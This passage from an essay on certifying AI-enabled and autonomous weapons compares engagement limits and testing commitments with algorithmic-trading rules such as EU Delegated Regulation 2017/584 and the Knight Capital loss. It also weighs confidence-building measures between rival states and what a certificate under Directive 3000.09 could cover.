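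Keeping the limit secret makes it harder to exploit, at least until the enemy works it out from the gun's behaviour. But one reason for having a limit is to reassure a neighbour, and a secret limit can't do that. Letting an operator quickly approve more shots reduces the conflict between these two aims, provided the operator has time to judge the situation and doesn't simply approve every request.

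### What trading firms certify

Trading firms can't inspect their competitors' algorithms either. The European Union's Delegated Regulation 2017/584, which took effect in 2018, required exchanges to have their members certify that they had tested their algorithms to avoid contributing to disorderly trading. Exchanges also had to give members a testing environment.

The firm certifies that it has tested its own algorithm, not that the market will stay orderly. It could hardly promise more, because an exchange can simulate a disorderly market but can't show the firm how its competitors' secret algorithms will respond to a new one.

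Such a certificate does not cover failures like the "flash crash" of May 2010, when, according to Scharre, the US stock market lost nearly 10 per cent of its value in minutes. He attributes the crash to a combination of fragile algorithms, high-speed trading, an unstable market and people who exploited the programs' predictable behaviour. Each firm could have tested its own program carefully and still missed that combination.

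Trading halts partly fill this gap in markets, but opposing armies have no shared operator to impose a halt. The limits that firms put on themselves are therefore the part of market regulation that transfers most easily to weapons.

The case of Knight Capital, an American trading firm, shows how much a self-imposed limit can reduce losses. In 2012 one of its algorithms began making mistaken trades at $2.6 million a second, and the firm lost $460 million in 45 minutes. If the losses built up evenly, an automatic stop after one minute would have kept them to about $10 million. The stop would have worked without any knowledge of the other traders, because the fault was in Knight's own software. It would have done much less to contain a crash that other firms were also causing.

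### Sharing tests and rules with a rival

Without an outside operator, rivals would have to agree among themselves on how to restrain their systems. In the Harvard International Review interview *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre suggested the 1972 American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea as one model for autonomous systems in contested areas. He also mentioned more openness about testing and about states' legal reviews of new weapons.

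Rules of behaviour could make a certificate's assumptions more reliable. If two navies agreed that their uncrewed boats would stay 500 metres apart and slow down when they met, each would have a signed commitment about behaviour it now has to guess. Norman's result gives some reason to expect both sides to keep such a rule in peacetime, since both gain by avoiding an accidental clash and can learn that the other complies, but in war either may gain by breaking it.

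*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* proposes that states publish how they test AI-enabled weapons, without the technical details, and share methods for limiting where a weapon operates unsupervised and for shutting it down safely. Over time they might allow some inspection, for instance by letting outsiders watch a system operate.

The essay's argument rests on the security dilemma, in which one state's preparations make others feel less safe, so they prepare too. A state that fears falling behind may field weapons before testing them properly. If it believes its rivals test carefully, it has less reason to hurry.

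The same fear discourages sharing information about safe design, which the essay acknowledges could help an adversary build more reliable weapons. Outsiders also can't tell from a weapon's shape whether it uses AI, and what they learn about its software soon goes out of date.

The essay suggests that a public commitment to careful testing can serve as a "costly signal" to other states. But a state gives up little by promising to test if nobody can check whether it keeps the promise. Letting outsiders observe the tests would be more convincing, which makes states less likely to agree to it.

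Some information is safer to share than the rest. A general method for making a drone land when it loses its radio link would mainly prevent accidents, whereas a list of the decoys that fool the drone would mainly help an enemy. The landing method still carries some risk, because an enemy who knows that a particular drone uses it could jam the radio to bring the drone down. States could therefore share the method and keep secret which of their weapons use it.

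In the Harvard International Review interview, Scharre was doubtful that a formal agreement would help if the leading military powers ignored it, and he questioned how much room there was for agreement between the United States, Russia and China. An incident channel requires less of them than a treaty on testing, because each side can use it to explain an accident without revealing how its weapon works. But the other side still has to believe the explanation, and a fast exchange between machines may be over before anyone uses the channel.

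### Is certification feasible, unnecessary or impossible?

People who disagree about certification often have different ideas of what a certificate states. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* treats rigorous testing before deployment as feasible and obligatory, but it doesn't demand proof that a weapon will succeed against every enemy. It accepts that testers may have to give up precise risk figures and tolerate some failures, if those failures do little harm. It also favours certifying a weapon's easier functions before its harder ones. An official could apply that idea to a cap on engagements, starting at five and raising it as evidence accumulates.

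A certificate can cover a limit on the number of shots a weapon fires, because that limit holds whatever the opponent does. The argument that certification is impossible doesn't apply to such a limit, though it is sound if certification requires predicting the encounter.

A weapon that attacks the wrong people or provokes a larger war may do its harm before anyone has learned from the first failure. This is a reason to certify weapons before using them, even though armies have always learned in battle which ones work.

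Under Directive 3000.09, officials could use limits on time and area to help show that a weapon will finish its engagements within the bounds its commander intended. Confidence in the weapon's performance against "adaptive adversaries" is harder to certify. A guaranteed minimum performance accounts for an adversary that adapts, but only if it chooses from a list of countermeasures, so officials would have to judge the list as carefully as the minimum itself.
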